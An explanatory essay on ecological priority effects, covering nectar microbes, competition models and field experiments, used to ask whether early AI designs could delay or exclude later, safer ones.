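# Priority effects and whether early AI systems shut out later, safer designs

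## What priority effects are and the question they raise about AI

In ecology, a priority effect occurs when the order in which species arrive changes how they affect one another. Two ponds or two flowers can offer the same conditions and be within reach of the same species, yet end up with different inhabitants because the species arrived in a different order. Biologists have found priority effects among plants, parasites, corals and gut bacteria. Something similar might happen with technologies, which raises the question of whether the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that companies deploy early could keep out safer ones that come later.

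Ecologists have studied priority effects closely in the nectar of the sticky monkeyflower, a shrub native to California and Oregon. The nectar is sterile when a flower opens. Hummingbirds then bring in yeasts and bacteria on their beaks and tongues, and which microbe arrives first is largely luck, since different birds carry different ones. Chappell, Dhami and colleagues (2022), in *Wide-ranging consequences of priority effects governed by an overarching factor*, sampled 1,152 flowers, 96 at each of 12 sites along about 200 kilometres of Californian coast. Bacteria dominated many flowers and yeasts dominated many others, but flowers with plenty of both were rarer than they would be if the two groups spread independently.

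A survey like that cannot show that arrival order was the cause. Some flowers may make nectar that suits bacteria, or neighbouring plants may share microbes. Distance between plants explained almost none of the variation, and neither climate nor sampling date predicted which microbes were abundant. Stronger evidence came from a laboratory experiment by Chappell and colleagues. They filled sterile plastic tubes with artificial nectar and added the most common nectar yeast and the most common nectar bacterium two days apart, in both orders. After five days, roughly the lifetime of a flower, early bacteria had strongly suppressed the yeast, and early yeast had suppressed the bacteria. The bacteria suppress yeast mainly by making the nectar acidic. This also matters to the plant, because hummingbirds drank less of the acidic nectar in a field experiment.

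In ecology, community assembly is the build-up of a local community from immigrants, and a place's species pool is the set of species that could reach it and settle there. A monkeyflower's species pool is the yeasts and bacteria that can live in nectar and travel by hummingbird. A species' niche includes both the conditions it needs to persist and its effects on those conditions, such as souring the nectar. Historical contingency is any effect that the order and timing of past events, such as fires or droughts, have on how a community assembles. A priority effect is a type of historical contingency in which the events are species' arrivals.

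Most research concerns early species that harm later ones, but early species can also help. Stroud, Delory and colleagues write in *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology* that some early strains of powdery mildew make it easier for later strains to infect the leaves of a common plantain. Competitors can also be strains of the same species, as the bee-gut experiments in *Priority effects drive strain-level community composition of honeybee gut microbiota* illustrate.

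### Strong competitors and ordinary succession

A newcomer's failure is weak evidence of a priority effect. The resident may be the better competitor, one that would have won from either starting position. Or the newcomer may have done badly only because it started late and had less time to grow. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to run both orders and also grow the species alone from the early and the late start. Chappell and colleagues combined the four measurements into one number for the yeast:

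PE = log(Y_after / Y_late) − log(Y_before / Y_early)

Y_after is the final density of yeast when the bacteria came first, and Y_before is its final density when the yeast came first. Y_late and Y_early are the densities yeast reaches when it starts alone at the same late and early times. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the bacteria cut the yeast to a tenth of its solitary density in both orders. The two terms are then equal and PE is zero, so there is no priority effect, even though competition may be fierce. If the bacteria instead cut the yeast to a hundredth of its solitary density when they come first and to a half when they come second, PE is about −1.7 with base-10 logarithms. The three wild yeast strains the team compared differed on this measure, so the strength of a priority effect can vary even within a species.

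Succession, the replacement of one kind of vegetation by another over time, is also easy to confuse with a priority effect, because some species arrive before others in both. Gleason (1926), in *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association*, described a beech and maple forest in northern Michigan that is logged and then burned by brush fires. Fireweed, raspberry and elder take over the clearing, but within a few years saplings of the original hardwoods overtop them and the forest returns. This would be a priority effect on the final community only if different pioneers led to a different forest, or to none. Gleason added that if loggers had also cleared every stand near enough to supply seed, the shrubs might have lasted a long time. They would then have persisted because the trees were missing from the species pool, not because the shrubs could keep them out.

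### From Candolle to Fukami

In 1820 the Genevan botanist Augustin-Pyramus de Candolle wrote that the first plants to establish themselves in a spot "tend, by the mere occupancy of space, to exclude other species" (quoted in Egerton, *History of Ecological Sciences, Part 54*). A century later, the most influential American theory gave this effect little importance. Frederic Clements, who had earlier called the plant formation a complex organism, argued in *Plant Succession* (1916) that succession always leads toward a climax determined by the climate. Under his theory, early arrivals could change the course of succession but not its final state.

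Henry Gleason, a botanist from Illinois, objected in 1917 and again in the 1926 article. Gleason asked readers to imagine a dozen miniature dunes heaped up behind driftwood on the shore of Lake Michigan. The wind brings few seeds, so a different plant may take hold on each dune, although the sand and weather are the same. The same can happen in newly dug pools in farmland, far from any marsh, where cattails may grow in one pool and bulrushes in another. As the pools silt up, willow seeds may turn one into a thicket, while a pool that happens to receive no shrubs becomes a meadow.

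These were illustrations, not experiments, and they don't demonstrate a priority effect. The young dunes differ because different seeds landed on them, which would happen even if earlier plants had no effect on later ones. Gleason also expected that, after enough years of seed dispersal, each plant association would tend to contain every nearby species that could grow there. But his argument rejected the idea that vegetation develops toward a single end state. If vegetation depends on which plants happen to immigrate as well as on the environment, it makes sense to ask whether the first immigrants affect the rest. Gleason convinced few people at the time, and according to Egerton, the idea became influential only after the Second World War.

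Wittmann and Fukami (2018) credit the term "priority effect" to a 1974 paper by the theoretical biologist Montgomery Slatkin. In the following decade, experimenters began testing the effects of arrival order in ponds. In *Priority Effects in Experimental Pond Communities*, Alford and Wilbur (1985) stocked 27 artificial ponds with hatchling toads and leopard frogs. They added each species on day 0, on day 6 or not at all, using three ponds for each of the nine combinations. This design let them separate the effect of a competitor's presence from the effect of its timing.

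In a companion experiment, Wilbur and Alford (1985), in *Priority Effects in Experimental Pond Communities*, waited until nearly all the toads had left the water and then added 500 hatchling treefrogs to each pond. They also added treefrogs to three ponds they had just filled. The treefrogs survived better, developed faster and grew larger in the new ponds. This shows that a habitat's history can affect a species that arrives after some of the earlier residents have gone. The comparison alone does not show that the tadpoles caused the difference, since an older pond differs from a new one in many ways.

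History mattered in some experiments but not in others. In experiments James Drake published in 1991, laboratory communities developed differently depending on the order in which species were added. In Ulrich Sommer's experiments, published the same year, phytoplankton cultures converged from different starting mixtures.

In 2015 the Stanford ecologist Tadashi Fukami reviewed the scattered findings in *Historical contingency in community assembly*. He sorted the mechanisms into niche preemption, in which early species use up what later ones need, and niche modification, in which early species change the environment that later ones meet. For priority effects to occur, he wrote, the species pool must contain species that can produce them on one another, and the early arrivals must grow fast enough to fill or alter the place before the others come. The literature remains fragmented. Stroud and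 colleagues analysed the citations of 902 studies and found clusters of researchers who seldom cite one another, partly because they use different terms, such as "incumbency" in paleobiology and "colonization resistance" in immunology.

### How long the difference lasts

Fukami's review distinguished three long-term outcomes. In alternative stable states, places with the same conditions and the same species pool settle into different communities that persist. In alternative transient states, the differences eventually disappear, though they may last very long. In compositional cycles, the community never settles. Species A might give way to B, B to C, and C to A again, and past arrivals determine which stage each place has reached.

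Ecologists disagree about whether transient effects should count as priority effects. Early work required a difference to outlast at least one complete turnover of individuals, but experiments on trees and other long-lived organisms rarely run long enough to show this. Many mathematical ecologists are stricter and recognize a priority effect only if communities would remain different at equilibrium, which rules out two communities that would converge after a thousand years.

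Stroud and colleagues think this definition is convenient for mathematical analysis but of little use in the field. Storms, fires and other disturbances disrupt most real communities before they reach a stable state. Even a temporary difference in vegetation can have lasting effects on soil organisms, or leave two communities in different conditions when a new stress arrives. I think the monkeyflower supports their view, because if bacteria suppress yeast for five days, the flower won't last long enough for the yeast to recover.

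In a mathematical model by Wittmann and Fukami, competitors exclude each other from local patches, but both survive in the region because rapid evolution lets the rarer species invade some patches and recover. In a partial parallel, the yeast evolved some resistance to the bacteria's priority effect when Chappell and colleagues grew it for 60 days in acidic nectar. They call the link between this result and coexistence in the wild highly speculative.

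### The question about AI

In this comparison, an AI design corresponds to a species. A design is a kind of AI system, defined by its architecture (the structure of the model's computations), its training method and how much it does without human approval. Several firms can sell products that share a design. Early designs might affect later ones in at least three ways. Engineers may build chips and software to suit the first successful architecture. Text that early models write may end up in later models' training data. And an agent ecosystem, meaning AI agents and the protocols, tools, services and users they depend on, may develop around how the first agents behave.

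Three claims about these possibilities are easily confused. The weakest is that early systems influence later ones. This could be true even if every later system is an improvement, and some of the influence could be helpful. A stronger claim is that early systems delay better ones. Supporting it requires showing that a safer design would have spread sooner without the incumbent. The strongest claim is that early systems permanently prevent a safer design from taking over, even though it would have kept its position had it come first. Permanent exclusion corresponds to alternative stable states, and delay corresponds to alternative transient states. Delay can still be serious because a safer design may arrive too late to prevent an accident.

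In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes forecasts in which people lose control to AI gradually and without much resistance. Jedlička argues that early technical and governance choices, which the paper calls "foundational imprints", have lasting effects on how later models behave and how companies deploy them. Examples include training data, alignment procedures and the choice between open and closed models. Some Chinese models, for instance, refuse politically sensitive requests in a way that fits the country's content rules.

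That example supports the claim of influence, since it suggests that the rules in force when developers build a model can shape its behaviour. It does not support the claims of delay or exclusion. Jedlička is cautious even about inheritance, writing that such differences "may be transmitted to successor systems". He also expects AI's path to branch and sometimes reverse, which is hard to reconcile with permanent exclusion. The paper's concepts come from institutional economics, where lock-in means that a choice becomes hard to undo once people have built on it. Its historical comparisons are meant as aids to thought, not as predictions.

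The ecological comparison needs the same caution. Developers can copy a rival's best features, whereas yeast cannot copy the bacterium's chemistry. Users can run two AI systems side by side, and a government can order one of them off the market. Researchers also cannot rerun the AI industry's development with the order of arrival reversed, as they could with species in the 27 ponds. Evidence has to come from narrower experiments on models, comparisons between firms or countries, and the record of earlier technologies.

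The controls in the nectar experiment apply to AI better than the biology does. A safer design that costs more to run, or does less for its users, might lose whether it came first or last. In that case, it would have lost to a stronger competitor, and releasing it earlier would not have saved it.

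## When arrival order decides which competitor wins

Two equations are enough to separate a newcomer that is the weaker competitor from one that merely came late. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, trace them to work that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra published in quick succession in the 1920s. Ke and Letten (2018), in *Coexistence theory and the frequency-dependence of priority effects*, write the model for two competing species like this:

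dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − a₁₁N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − a₂₁N₁ − a₂₂N₂)

Let species 1 be the incumbent and species 2 the newcomer. N₁ and N₂ are their population densities, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those densities change. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ are per individual, when both species are so scarce that crowding doesn't slow them. The a's are competition coefficients, which measure how much each individual slows growth. The first subscript marks the species being slowed and the second the species slowing it, so each incumbent slows its own species by a₁₁ and the newcomer by a₂₁. The bracket is the fraction of a species' full growth rate that remains after crowding. When it is zero the population stops growing, and when it is negative the population shrinks.

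Suppose the incumbent has the place to itself. It grows until 1 − a₁₁N₁ = 0, which means that it settles at a density of 1/a₁₁. Now add a handful of newcomers, few enough that their effects on themselves and on the incumbent are negligible. Putting N₁ = 1/a₁₁ and N₂ ≈ 0 into the second equation gives the newcomer's growth per individual:

r₂(1 − a₂₁/a₁₁)

Ecologists call this the invasion growth rate. It is positive if a₂₁ is smaller than a₁₁, so a rare newcomer can grow only if the incumbent limits the newcomer less than it limits itself. The newcomer's growth rate r₂ affects how quickly it rises or dies out, but not which of the two happens. If the incumbent had arrived second instead, its invasion growth rate would be r₁(1 − a₁₂/a₂₂).

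The signs of these two rates determine the outcome, as Zou, Schreiber and Rudolf (2023) explain in *Stage-mediated priority effects and season lengths shape long-term competition dynamics*. If both are positive, each species can recover from rarity and the two coexist. If one is positive and the other negative, the same species wins whichever arrives first. If both are negative, neither can invade an established population of the other. This mutual non-invasibility requires a₂₁ > a₁₁ and a₁₂ > a₂₂, meaning that each species limits the other more than it limits itself. The rarer species is then limited more strongly because it mostly meets competitors, while the more common species mostly meets its own kind. Being common therefore helps a species stay common, which is called positive frequency dependence.

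Strong competition between two species isn't enough to make arrival order decide the winner. In a numerical example by Ke and Letten, the two species have competitive effects of 0.96 and 0.8 on each other. They coexist when each limits itself by 1.4. When each limits itself by only 0.64, the species that starts at a density of 1 eliminates the one that starts at 0.2, and swapping the starting densities reverses the outcome.

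The invasion test has limits. Ecologists at first regarded it as a rule of thumb, and Clark and colleagues warn that in communities of many species, coexistence is not guaranteed even when every species has a positive invasion growth rate. A species that needs a minimum number of individuals to breed would fail the test even in an empty habitat, so failure does not prove that an incumbent is keeping a newcomer out. The test also covers only small introductions, and a newcomer that fails it might still succeed by arriving in large numbers.

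### A better competitor shut out

Suppose both self-limitation coefficients, a₁₁ and a₂₂, are 1, and the newcomer's effect on the incumbent, a₁₂, is 1.5. Only the incumbent's effect on the newcomer, a₂₁, then varies.

If the incumbent's effect on the newcomer is also 1.5, the species are evenly matched. A rare newcomer grows at r₂(1 − 1.5), or −0.5r₂, and dies out. If the incumbent's effect is 1.1, the newcomer is the better competitor, since it suppresses the incumbent more than the incumbent suppresses it. But its growth rate when rare is −0.1r₂, so it still dies out, only more slowly. Had it arrived first, it would have excluded the other species, whose growth rate when rare would have been −0.5r₁. The newcomer loses only because it arrived second, and permanent exclusion of a safer AI design would work the same way.

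If the incumbent's effect falls slightly, from 1.1 to 0.9, the incumbent limits the newcomer less than it limits itself. The newcomer then grows at 0.1r₂ and continues growing until it has replaced the incumbent. The incumbent cannot recover against an established population of newcomers, so arrival order no longer matters.

### How large a start the newcomer needs

For the two cases in which a rare newcomer fails, the same equations show how many individuals would have been enough. If both species have the same growth rate r, subtracting one growth rate per individual from the other gives the change in their ratio:

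d/dt ln(N₂/N₁) = r[(a₁₂ − a₂₂)N₂ − (a₂₁ − a₁₁)N₁]

When each competitor's effect on the other is 1.5, the right-hand side becomes 0.5r(N₂ − N₁). If the newcomer starts with the smaller population, its share shrinks, which increases its disadvantage until it disappears. If it starts with the larger one, the incumbent disappears. With equal numbers, the two could settle at 0.4 each, but the slightest disturbance would lead to one of them disappearing. To displace an incumbent at its full density of 1, the newcomer would have to arrive at a density above 1, which is more than the habitat can support for long.

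A newcomer that competes better can win from a smaller starting population. When the incumbent's effect on the newcomer is 1.1, the newcomer gains ground if 0.5N₂ exceeds 0.1N₁, so it has to start with more than a fifth of the incumbent's numbers. Unequal growth rates would move these thresholds but not change the result of the invasion test. The economist W. Brian Arthur's model of technology adoption has a comparable tipping point, with adopters in place of organisms.

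Giometto, Nelson and Murray (2021), in *Antagonism between killer yeast strains as an experimental model for biological nucleation*, looked for such a threshold in living cells. They engineered strains of baker's yeast to release two toxins, each harmless to the strain that makes it, and used galactose and copper to control how much toxin the cells produced. In well-mixed liquid, the strain that won when both started in equal numbers lost when its starting share was too low. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, and different strains won in cultures with nearly the same starting mixture.

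The team then spread the weaker killer evenly over agar plates, placed droplets of the stronger one on top, and transferred the populations to fresh plates 13 times. Every patch of the stronger strain that began smaller than about 12 square millimetres died out. Larger patches shrank at first and then spread, except one that kept shrinking, whose cells had become weaker killers. In a control experiment with strains that made no toxin, patches kept their size, so the threshold came from the antagonism rather than the procedure.

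Space adds a further obstacle, because a patch of newcomers has to advance along its edge. *Nucleation beyond Equilibrium* (Lequin, Biroli and Scalliet, 2026) analyses the Lotka-Volterra model with dispersal and random fluctuations. Where two strongly antagonistic species meet, both become sparse, which slows the better competitor's advance. Random fluctuations can carry a patch past the critical size, but the chance falls steeply as the species harm each other more, even if the newcomer's advantage stays the same. For small patches on a surface, the logarithm of the chance of success is roughly proportional to −(a₁₂ + a₂₁ − 2)/(a₁₂ − a₂₁), where a₁₂ and a₂₁ are the species' effects on each other. If these are 1.5 and 1.1, the fraction is 1.5. Raising both by 1 leaves the newcomer's advantage at 0.4 but increases the fraction to 6.5. Lequin and colleagues checked the theory against simulations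 and propose microbial experiments to test it.

### Fitness differences and destabilizing differences

Four coefficients are awkward to compare across species, so ecologists condense them into two quantities. One is the fitness difference, the overall competitive advantage of one species over the other regardless of order. The other measures whether the species limit each other more or less than they limit themselves. Zou and Rudolf (2023), in *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects*, give formulas for both:

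ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁ / a₁₁a₂₂)

κ₂/κ₁ = [(λ₂ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)] × √(a₁₁a₁₂ / a₂₂a₂₁)

Here ρ (rho) measures the species' effects on each other relative to their effects on themselves, and κ₂/κ₁ (kappa) is the newcomer's fitness divided by the incumbent's. The formulas come from a model with yearly time steps, where λ is the factor by which an uncrowded population multiplies each year. In the Lotka-Volterra equations above, the growth rate multiplies the whole bracket, so the λ term drops out and only the square root remains.

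Ecologists call 1 − ρ the stabilization potential. A positive value helps species to coexist. A negative value is a destabilizing difference, and order decides the winner if the destabilizing difference is large enough relative to the fitness difference:

ρ > κ₂/κ₁ > 1/ρ

This is the invasion test in another form. In the Lotka-Volterra case, multiplying ρ by the fitness ratio gives a₁₂/a₂₂, and dividing ρ by it gives a₂₁/a₁₁. Both results exceed 1 exactly when the inequality holds. For the worked example, the numbers are:

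| Incumbent's effect on newcomer | ρ | Fitness ratio (newcomer to incumbent) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | The established species wins |
| 1.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | The established species wins |
| 0.9 | 1.16 | 1.29 | The newcomer wins in either order |

In the bottom row, ρ is still above 1, so the destabilizing difference remains, but the newcomer's advantage is now larger. Changing a single coefficient moved both quantities, so it would be a mistake to treat them as separate causes that an experimenter could adjust one at a time.

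Arrival order can decide which of two species wins under either of two conditions. The first is that destabilizing effects are strong. Fukami, Mordecai and Ostling (2016), in *A framework for priority effects*, illustrate this with plants that change how often a place burns. Fire-adapted plants drop dry litter that feeds fires, while fire-sensitive ones keep the ground moist. If such effects are strong enough, a head start can outweigh even a large fitness difference. The second condition is that the species are so evenly matched that a mild destabilizing effect is enough. Fukami and colleagues suggest this may be why riverside plants showed stronger priority effects in dry soil than in wet soil, since drought may hold all of them back to a similar level. A community should be hardest to shift when both conditions hold.

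### Four yeasts in six nectars

Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, measured both quantities in yeasts from the nectar of the sticky monkeyflower. They used four strains from three species and treated each strain as a separate competitor. They made six versions of artificial nectar by combining two sugar levels (20% and 40%) with three levels of acidity. In each version, one yeast grew alone for two days in a well holding nine microlitres. The researchers then added a small number of cells of a second yeast and let the two compete for two more days. They repeated every combination eight times.

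From the cell counts they calculated each yeast's sensitivity to competition, which is the fraction of its solitary growth rate that it lost when invading:

S = (growth alone − growth when invading) / growth alone

A value above 1 means the invader's population shrank. In the Lotka-Volterra model, the newcomer's S equals a₂₁/a₁₁, the ratio that decides the invasion test, so the experiment measured that ratio without estimating the four coefficients separately.

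Six pairs of yeasts in six nectars make 36 combinations, but Grainger and colleagues left out four in which one yeast could not grow even by itself. Of the remaining 32, 13 showed priority effects and 19 showed exclusion of one yeast by the other regardless of order. No pair met the condition for coexistence. The outcome was statistically clear in six of the 13 priority effects and eight of the 19 exclusions, where the 95% confidence interval stayed on one side of the boundary between the two outcomes. The other 18 combinations could each belong in the opposite group, so the split of 13 to 19 is uncertain.

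The yeasts formed a strict ranking that held in every nectar. A lower-ranked yeast never invaded a higher-ranked one, but under some conditions it could keep the higher-ranked one out by arriving first. These priority effects resemble the worked example with an effect of 1.1, in which the better competitor fails because it arrives late.

Priority effects were more likely in nectar with more sugar. The added sugar reduced the fitness differences between the yeasts and had no detectable effect on the destabilizing differences, which were then more often large enough for the weaker yeast to win when it arrived first. Lower acidity reduced the destabilizing differences and, less clearly, the fitness differences. This made the yeasts more interchangeable but didn't change how common priority effects were.

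Grainger and colleagues replaced some of the nectar every day to keep the first yeast from using up all the food. In a further test, large additions of amino acids reversed few of the priority effects. The team did not identify the mechanism. It is also unclear how common such effects are elsewhere. In earlier studies that measured these quantities, mostly on annual plants, an average of 17% of species interactions had destabilizing differences, but those researchers were looking for coexistence and usually dropped such pairs from further analysis.

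### When numbers matter and when timing matters

In the Lotka-Volterra model the coefficients stay fixed, and an early start helps only because it gives a species time to multiply. The outcome depends on how common each species is when they begin to compete, which Zou and Rudolf call a frequency-dependent priority effect. An experimenter can produce the same effect by introducing both species at once, with more of one than the other.

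In a trait-dependent priority effect, arrival time changes the coefficients. A dragonfly larva that hatches early may be large enough to eat the ones that hatch later. Reef fish that settle first become more aggressive toward latecomers. Each early arriver then has a stronger effect on its competitors, even if the two species are equally numerous, so an experimenter has to know how far apart they arrived. To model this, Zou and Rudolf replace the fixed coefficient a₁₂ with a function of the difference in arrival times. Changing the coefficients also changes ρ and the fitness ratio. As a result, while a frequency-dependent effect can only switch the winner, a trait-dependent effect can also turn coexistence into exclusion, or change how abundant each species is while both survive.

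Much of the classic theory is about the early species outnumbering the later one, but many of the experiments test timing. Zou and Rudolf reviewed 268 experiments and could compare the duration of 257 with the organisms' lifespans. Of these, 109 lasted one generation or less, which is usually too short for the early species to gain numbers by breeding. Alford and Wilbur added hatchling toads and frogs to ponds six days apart, which was also too short a gap for them to breed. Of the 222 studies that varied arrival time, only 58 went beyond comparing early, late and simultaneous arrival, so few measured how the effect grows with the delay.

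The distinction affects what someone could do about an unwanted incumbent. Zou and Rudolf note that restoring a habitat may require changing the species' relative numbers in one case and the timing of their arrival in the other. By analogy, if an AI design held its position only because of its number of users, a rival with a large enough launch could displace it. If its early release had also made it a stronger competitor per user, matching its number of users would not be enough.

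Both kinds of effect can operate in the same place. When bacteria sour the monkeyflower's nectar, yeast that arrives later grows more slowly, which is a trait-dependent effect. Over a longer period, the acidity can favour further bacterial growth, which adds a frequency-dependent effect. The two effects can also favour different species. In a simulation by Zou and Rudolf, one species established itself several years before its competitor, but the competitor emerged earlier each year. Emerging first let the competitor feed faster, and it eventually eliminated the initially more numerous species.

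Zou and Rudolf's later experiment, described in *Consequences of phenological shifts are determined by the number of generations* (2026), found signs of both in two species of flour beetle. They added eggs of the two species to flour in several ratios, either together or 6, 12 or 18 days apart. In general, the earlier a species arrived, the more strongly each of its members suppressed the other species, partly because its older larvae ate more of the competitor's eggs. Over a single generation, the estimated competition coefficients implied that either species would exclude the other if it arrived several days earlier. They also implied that if the two arrived together, the species that was more numerous at the start would tend to win. Over two or three generations, arrival time made less difference to the predicted outcome, although the coefficients did not weaken consistently.

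## How early species exclude or help later ones

An early species can hinder a later one by using up its food (niche preemption), making the habitat less suitable for it (niche modification), or having had time to adapt (monopolization). These mechanisms can produce the same competition coefficient, but they present the latecomer with different obstacles.

### Niche preemption

Early species can preempt nutrients, light or space. Fargione, Brown and Tilman (2003), in *Community assembly and invasion*, looked for preemption in prairie plots at Cedar Creek, Minnesota. Researchers had seeded 147 bare plots there in 1994, each with one to 24 species. Three years later, when the plants were mature, the team scattered seed of 27 other species over part of every plot. In 1999 they measured how much ground the newcomers covered.

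The plants belonged to four groups: warm-season grasses, cool-season grasses, legumes, and forbs (here, broad-leaved wildflowers other than legumes). Each established group held back newcomers of its own group most, though in legumes this tendency was too weak to be statistically clear in this analysis. After allowing for the other groups, the correlation between established forbs and incoming forbs was −0.36, compared with −0.03 to −0.12 for the other three groups of newcomers.

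Fargione and colleagues think the groups get nitrogen at different times and from different places. Warm-season grasses draw it from the soil in the hot months, and cool-season grasses earlier in the year. Many forbs root more deeply, and legumes can use nitrogen from the air. Warm-season grasses suppressed newcomers of every group. In midsummer, plots with only these grasses had about a third as much soil nitrate as plots with only legumes. Newcomers did best where the residents had left nitrate, light and bare ground unused. Incoming legumes covered 10% of the ground in plots with one established group, but only 3% in plots with all four.

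This experiment is good evidence that residents exclude newcomers by using up resources, but weak evidence that arrival order decides who wins. The team never reversed the order, and every group could still invade. Each group also did better where its own kind was rare, which favours coexistence.

In the experiment reported in *Priority effects drive strain-level community composition of honeybee gut microbiota*, researchers in Lausanne raised bees without their normal gut bacteria and fed them two bacterial communities three days apart, reversing the order for some of the bees. Both communities contained the same 12 species, but mostly different strains of them. The team arranged the strains into six pairs of communities so that each strain was tested in different combinations. A week after the second feeding, the bees' guts resembled those of bees that had received only the first community.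 Of the 19 strains tested, 17 colonized significantly fewer bees when they came second. Several of them almost disappeared, while one strain of *Lactobacillus apis* did nearly as well as when it came first.

The total number of bacteria in a bee's gut did not depend on how many strains the bee had swallowed, so the later strains were competing for places that the first strains already held. The researchers did not measure whether food or space was limiting.

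Preemption makes arrival order matter only if competitors need the same resources and are about equally strong. A legume that takes nitrogen from the air, for example, loses little when a grass uses up the nitrate in the soil. Strains of one species are likely to meet both conditions, so the Lausanne team expected strong effects among them.

Even complete overlap in resource use does not guarantee permanent exclusion. Two equally strong strains that use the same food in the same way limit each other exactly as much as they limit themselves, so the latecomer stays rare, but only chance would eliminate it. Grainger and colleagues point out that a species can harm its rival more than itself by using up more of the resource that most limits the rival. In their own nectar yeasts, they suspect subtler causes, such as toxins, or enzymes that help a yeast's own kind digest sugar.

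Preemption ends when resources become free again, for example because the incumbent dies. Birds and placental mammals diversified rapidly after the mass extinction that killed the non-avian dinosaurs. Paleobiologists often take such bursts as evidence that incumbents had been holding other groups back, but Stroud and colleagues note that researchers cannot run experiments on the fossil record.

The Lausanne team left one strain at a time out of the first community and checked whether the later strain of the same species then did better. Most did, but they regained at most half of the abundance they had lost by arriving late. Later strains of other species also gained, especially those in the same genus, so the team concluded that related species had been occupying part of the same niche. A latecomer may therefore gain little from the removal of its closest competitor if several others use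 the same resources.

### Niche modification

The souring of monkeyflower nectar is a well-documented case of niche modification because Chappell and colleagues studied it in laboratory tubes and in flowers, then tested whether yeast could adapt to it.

Fresh monkeyflower nectar is close to neutral, with a pH of about 7.5. In the laboratory tubes, nectar with denser bacteria was more acidic, and bacterial density accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in pH. The team then grew yeast alone in nectar they had acidified to pH 3. The yeast grew poorly from a small founding population but normally from a large one. The acid did not harm the bacteria.

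This dependence on numbers makes arrival order important. Yeast that arrives first is already abundant when the bacteria arrive, so acidity does it little damage, but yeast that arrives second starts with few cells in nectar that is already sour. Early yeast probably affects the bacteria through preemption, because it uses up amino acids they need.

To check whether the same thing happens in real flowers, the team measured nectar pH in 576 flowers at two sites in 2022. The values clustered around 7.8, 5.5 and 2.6, similar to the levels that real nectar had reached in an earlier laboratory experiment with no microbes, with yeast and with an acid-producing bacterium, respectively. Older flowers and those that pollinators had visited were more often acidic, as one would expect if microbes need transport to reach a flower and time to sour its nectar. Among 62 flowers at a third site, those with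 more bacteria had more acidic nectar. These field results are correlations, but they fit the mechanism that the tube experiments established.

To see whether yeast could escape the effect, Chappell and colleagues chose the strain that early bacteria had hurt most. They grew four separate populations of it in each of three nectars and moved them to fresh nectar 30 times over 60 days, about as long as a flowering season. The first nectar had a pH of 6. The team used hydrochloric acid to bring the second to a pH of 3. Bacteria had lowered the pH of the third to about 3 before the team filtered them out.

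The team then made the evolved yeasts compete with bacteria, starting them at either 10,000 or 10 cells per microlitre. Early bacteria did less harm to yeast from the two acidic nectars than to the original strain or to yeast from the pH 6 nectar. Added acid alone was enough to produce this resistance, which supports acidity as the main cause. Resistance may have a drawback, because the more resistant yeasts tended to grow slightly worse alone in ordinary nectar, but the statistical evidence was borderline.

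Genome sequencing confirmed that the yeasts had changed genetically. Most of the changes of one common type appeared in all three nectars and probably reflected laboratory conditions. A few were typical of the acidic nectars and lay near genes for making amino acids. The researchers could not tell which changes produced the resistance.

A latecomer can therefore overcome this kind of modification by tolerating the new conditions or arriving in large numbers. Removing the early species may not be enough, since the third nectar stayed acidic after the bacteria were gone and yeast still had to adapt to it. Some food makers use the same mechanism by adding bacteria that produce antimicrobial compounds at an early stage of making cheese or sourdough, which can extend the food's shelf life.

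### When early arrivals help

The same kind of change can make a place better for later species, an effect ecologists call facilitation. Desert shrubs cast shade where small annual plants can survive the heat. Bacteria around plant roots can add nitrogen to the soil. In the infant gut, some early microbes break large molecules into smaller ones that other microbes can absorb.

An early species that improves a site for later ones usually also uses some of the site's resources. A shrub that shades an annual plant, for example, may take up water the annual needs. Stroud and colleagues write that facilitation occurs only if the benefit of the changed environment outweighs the loss of resources. The same early species could therefore help one later species and harm another.

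The prairie experiment shows how hard the balance can be to detect. Legume plots had the most nitrate in their soil, which should have helped incoming grasses and forbs. The estimated effects of established legumes on those groups were positive, but small enough that they could have been due to chance. Stroud and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how common or strong facilitation is in nature. Much of the standard theory cannot be used to answer this question because it defines priority effects as exclusion.

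### Monopolization

In monopolization, an early species evolves to suit local conditions before a competitor arrives. The later species then faces residents that are both more numerous and better adapted to the place than the first settlers were.

Morita and Yamamichi (2024), in *Character displacement or priority effects*, modelled a resident species that can evolve and a newcomer that cannot. Time runs in steps, like the yearly generations of an annual plant. Each species has a trait, x, which affects both how many offspring it produces and how strongly it competes with the other. In their main example, the number of offspring without crowding is

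λ = 100 × exp(−x²)

and the effect of each species on the other is

a = 1.1 × exp[−(x₁ − x₂)²]

Each species limits its own growth with a coefficient of 1, and the best trait value for the habitat is 0. The newcomer's trait, x₂, stays at −0.1, so the newcomer is already well adapted. The resident's trait, x₁, starts at 0.5. As the resident adapts, it produces more offspring but also becomes more like the newcomer and competes with it more strongly.

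While the resident is alone, its trait moves 2% of the remaining distance toward 0 at each step. Its population settles at λ₁ − 1, so a rare newcomer multiplies at each step by λ₂ / [1 + a(λ₁ − 1)]. With these values, the newcomer's prospects worsen as follows:

| Time of the newcomer's arrival | Resident's trait | Effect of each species on the other | Rare newcomer multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
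| Step 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.65 |
| Step 25 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| Step 50 | 0.18 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| After full adaptation | 0 | 1.09 | 0.91 |

In the simulations, the newcomer arrived at a tenth of the resident's starting density. When it arrived at step 25, it became common while the resident was still poorly adapted. Competition then favoured residents that differed from the newcomer, so the resident's trait moved away from the newcomer's (character displacement) and the two species coexisted. When the newcomer arrived at step 50, it could barely grow, and the resident kept adapting until the newcomer died out.

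Timing affected the outcome only when the two species could compete strongly and had nearly equal maximum numbers of offspring. Under those conditions, faster evolution by the resident made exclusion more likely, while a larger group of newcomers made coexistence more likely even after a long delay. The newcomer's inability to evolve is a strong assumption, though Morita and Yamamichi suggest it could hold where immigrants keep arriving from a population adapted to conditions elsewhere.

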